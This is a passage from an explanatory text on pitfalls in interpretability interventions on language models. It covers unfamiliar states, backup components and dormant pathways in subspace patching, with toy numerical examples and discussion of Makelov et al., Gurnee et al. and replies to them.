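| Unfamiliar states | The output changes because the state is abnormal | Use values from real prompts, and compare with random changes of the same length |
| Backup components | The output stays the same although the model uses the content | Hold later components at their original values |
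| Dormant pathways | The edit acts through a route that is normally inactive | Replace the whole state at the same place, and test the parts of the direction separately |

Removing a single direction can put the model in an unfamiliar state, just as removing a whole layer can, and substituting an average value again helps. If a coordinate normally lies between 8 and 12, setting it to 10 removes the information in its variation with less disruption than setting it to 0. Doubling the strength of a swap, as Gurnee and colleagues did, carries a similar risk, so the extra 25 successes are weaker evidence than the first 76.

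**Backup components** take over when another component stops working. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score for "Paris", and a later one adds 3 only if the first has added nothing. Removing the first leaves the score unchanged, so the first component looks unused. If the researcher also holds the later component at its original output of 0, the score falls by 3, but the model is then running with a combination of values that might never occur naturally.

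Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of control to test how the remainder of each concept's direction had its effect. When they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values, the success rate of swaps along the remainder fell from 28% to 6%. Most of the effect therefore came from later layers reconstructing the concept in a form the J-lens can detect.

**Dormant pathways** are harder to detect. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda examined subspace patching, which replaces a state's component along chosen directions with the component from another prompt. Researchers often find those directions with distributed alignment search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes how this method starts from a proposed algorithm, such as going from Louvre to France to Paris, and uses gradient descent to find the part of the state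 that behaves like the "France" step under interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match the algorithm's after the same change to both.

The search can find a direction that works for the wrong reason. Suppose later layers ignore the first coordinate of a state and use the second. The first coordinate differs between prompts, but the second is always 0:

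| State | First coordinate (ignored) | Second coordinate (used) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −4 | 0 |
| Other prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Original, patched along (1, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Original, with the whole state replaced | 4 | 0 |

Patching along either coordinate alone doesn't change the output. But patching along the diagonal (1, 1) turns the difference of 8 in the ignored coordinate into a change of 4 in both coordinates. The second coordinate now has a value that neither prompt gives it, so the output may change. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. They prove that, in this kind of setting, the misleading patch with the largest effect weights the two directions equally.

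Checking the size of the edit wouldn't reveal the problem, because the patch moves the state by 5.7, less than the distance of 8 between the two natural states. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same point about edits made with learned directions, which can activate a dormant pathway without being longer than the natural difference between two states.

Replacing the whole state does reveal it, because the second coordinate then stays at 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* applies this comparison to results from Makelov and colleagues on sentences that mention two people, where the model has to choose the right name. Patching an illusory direction in an MLP reduced the difference between the two names' logits by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%.

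Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also qualify as illusions, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but still credit the examples with advancing the field.

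The whole-state comparison can also flag a direction that doesn't rely on a dormant pathway. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than replacing the whole state. For example, suppose later layers add the first coordinate to the score for "Paris" and subtract the second, and both coordinates are 0 on one prompt and 4 on another. Patching only the first coordinate raises the score by 4, while replacing the whole state leaves it unchanged. The model does use the first coordinate, but the second normally cancels its effect.
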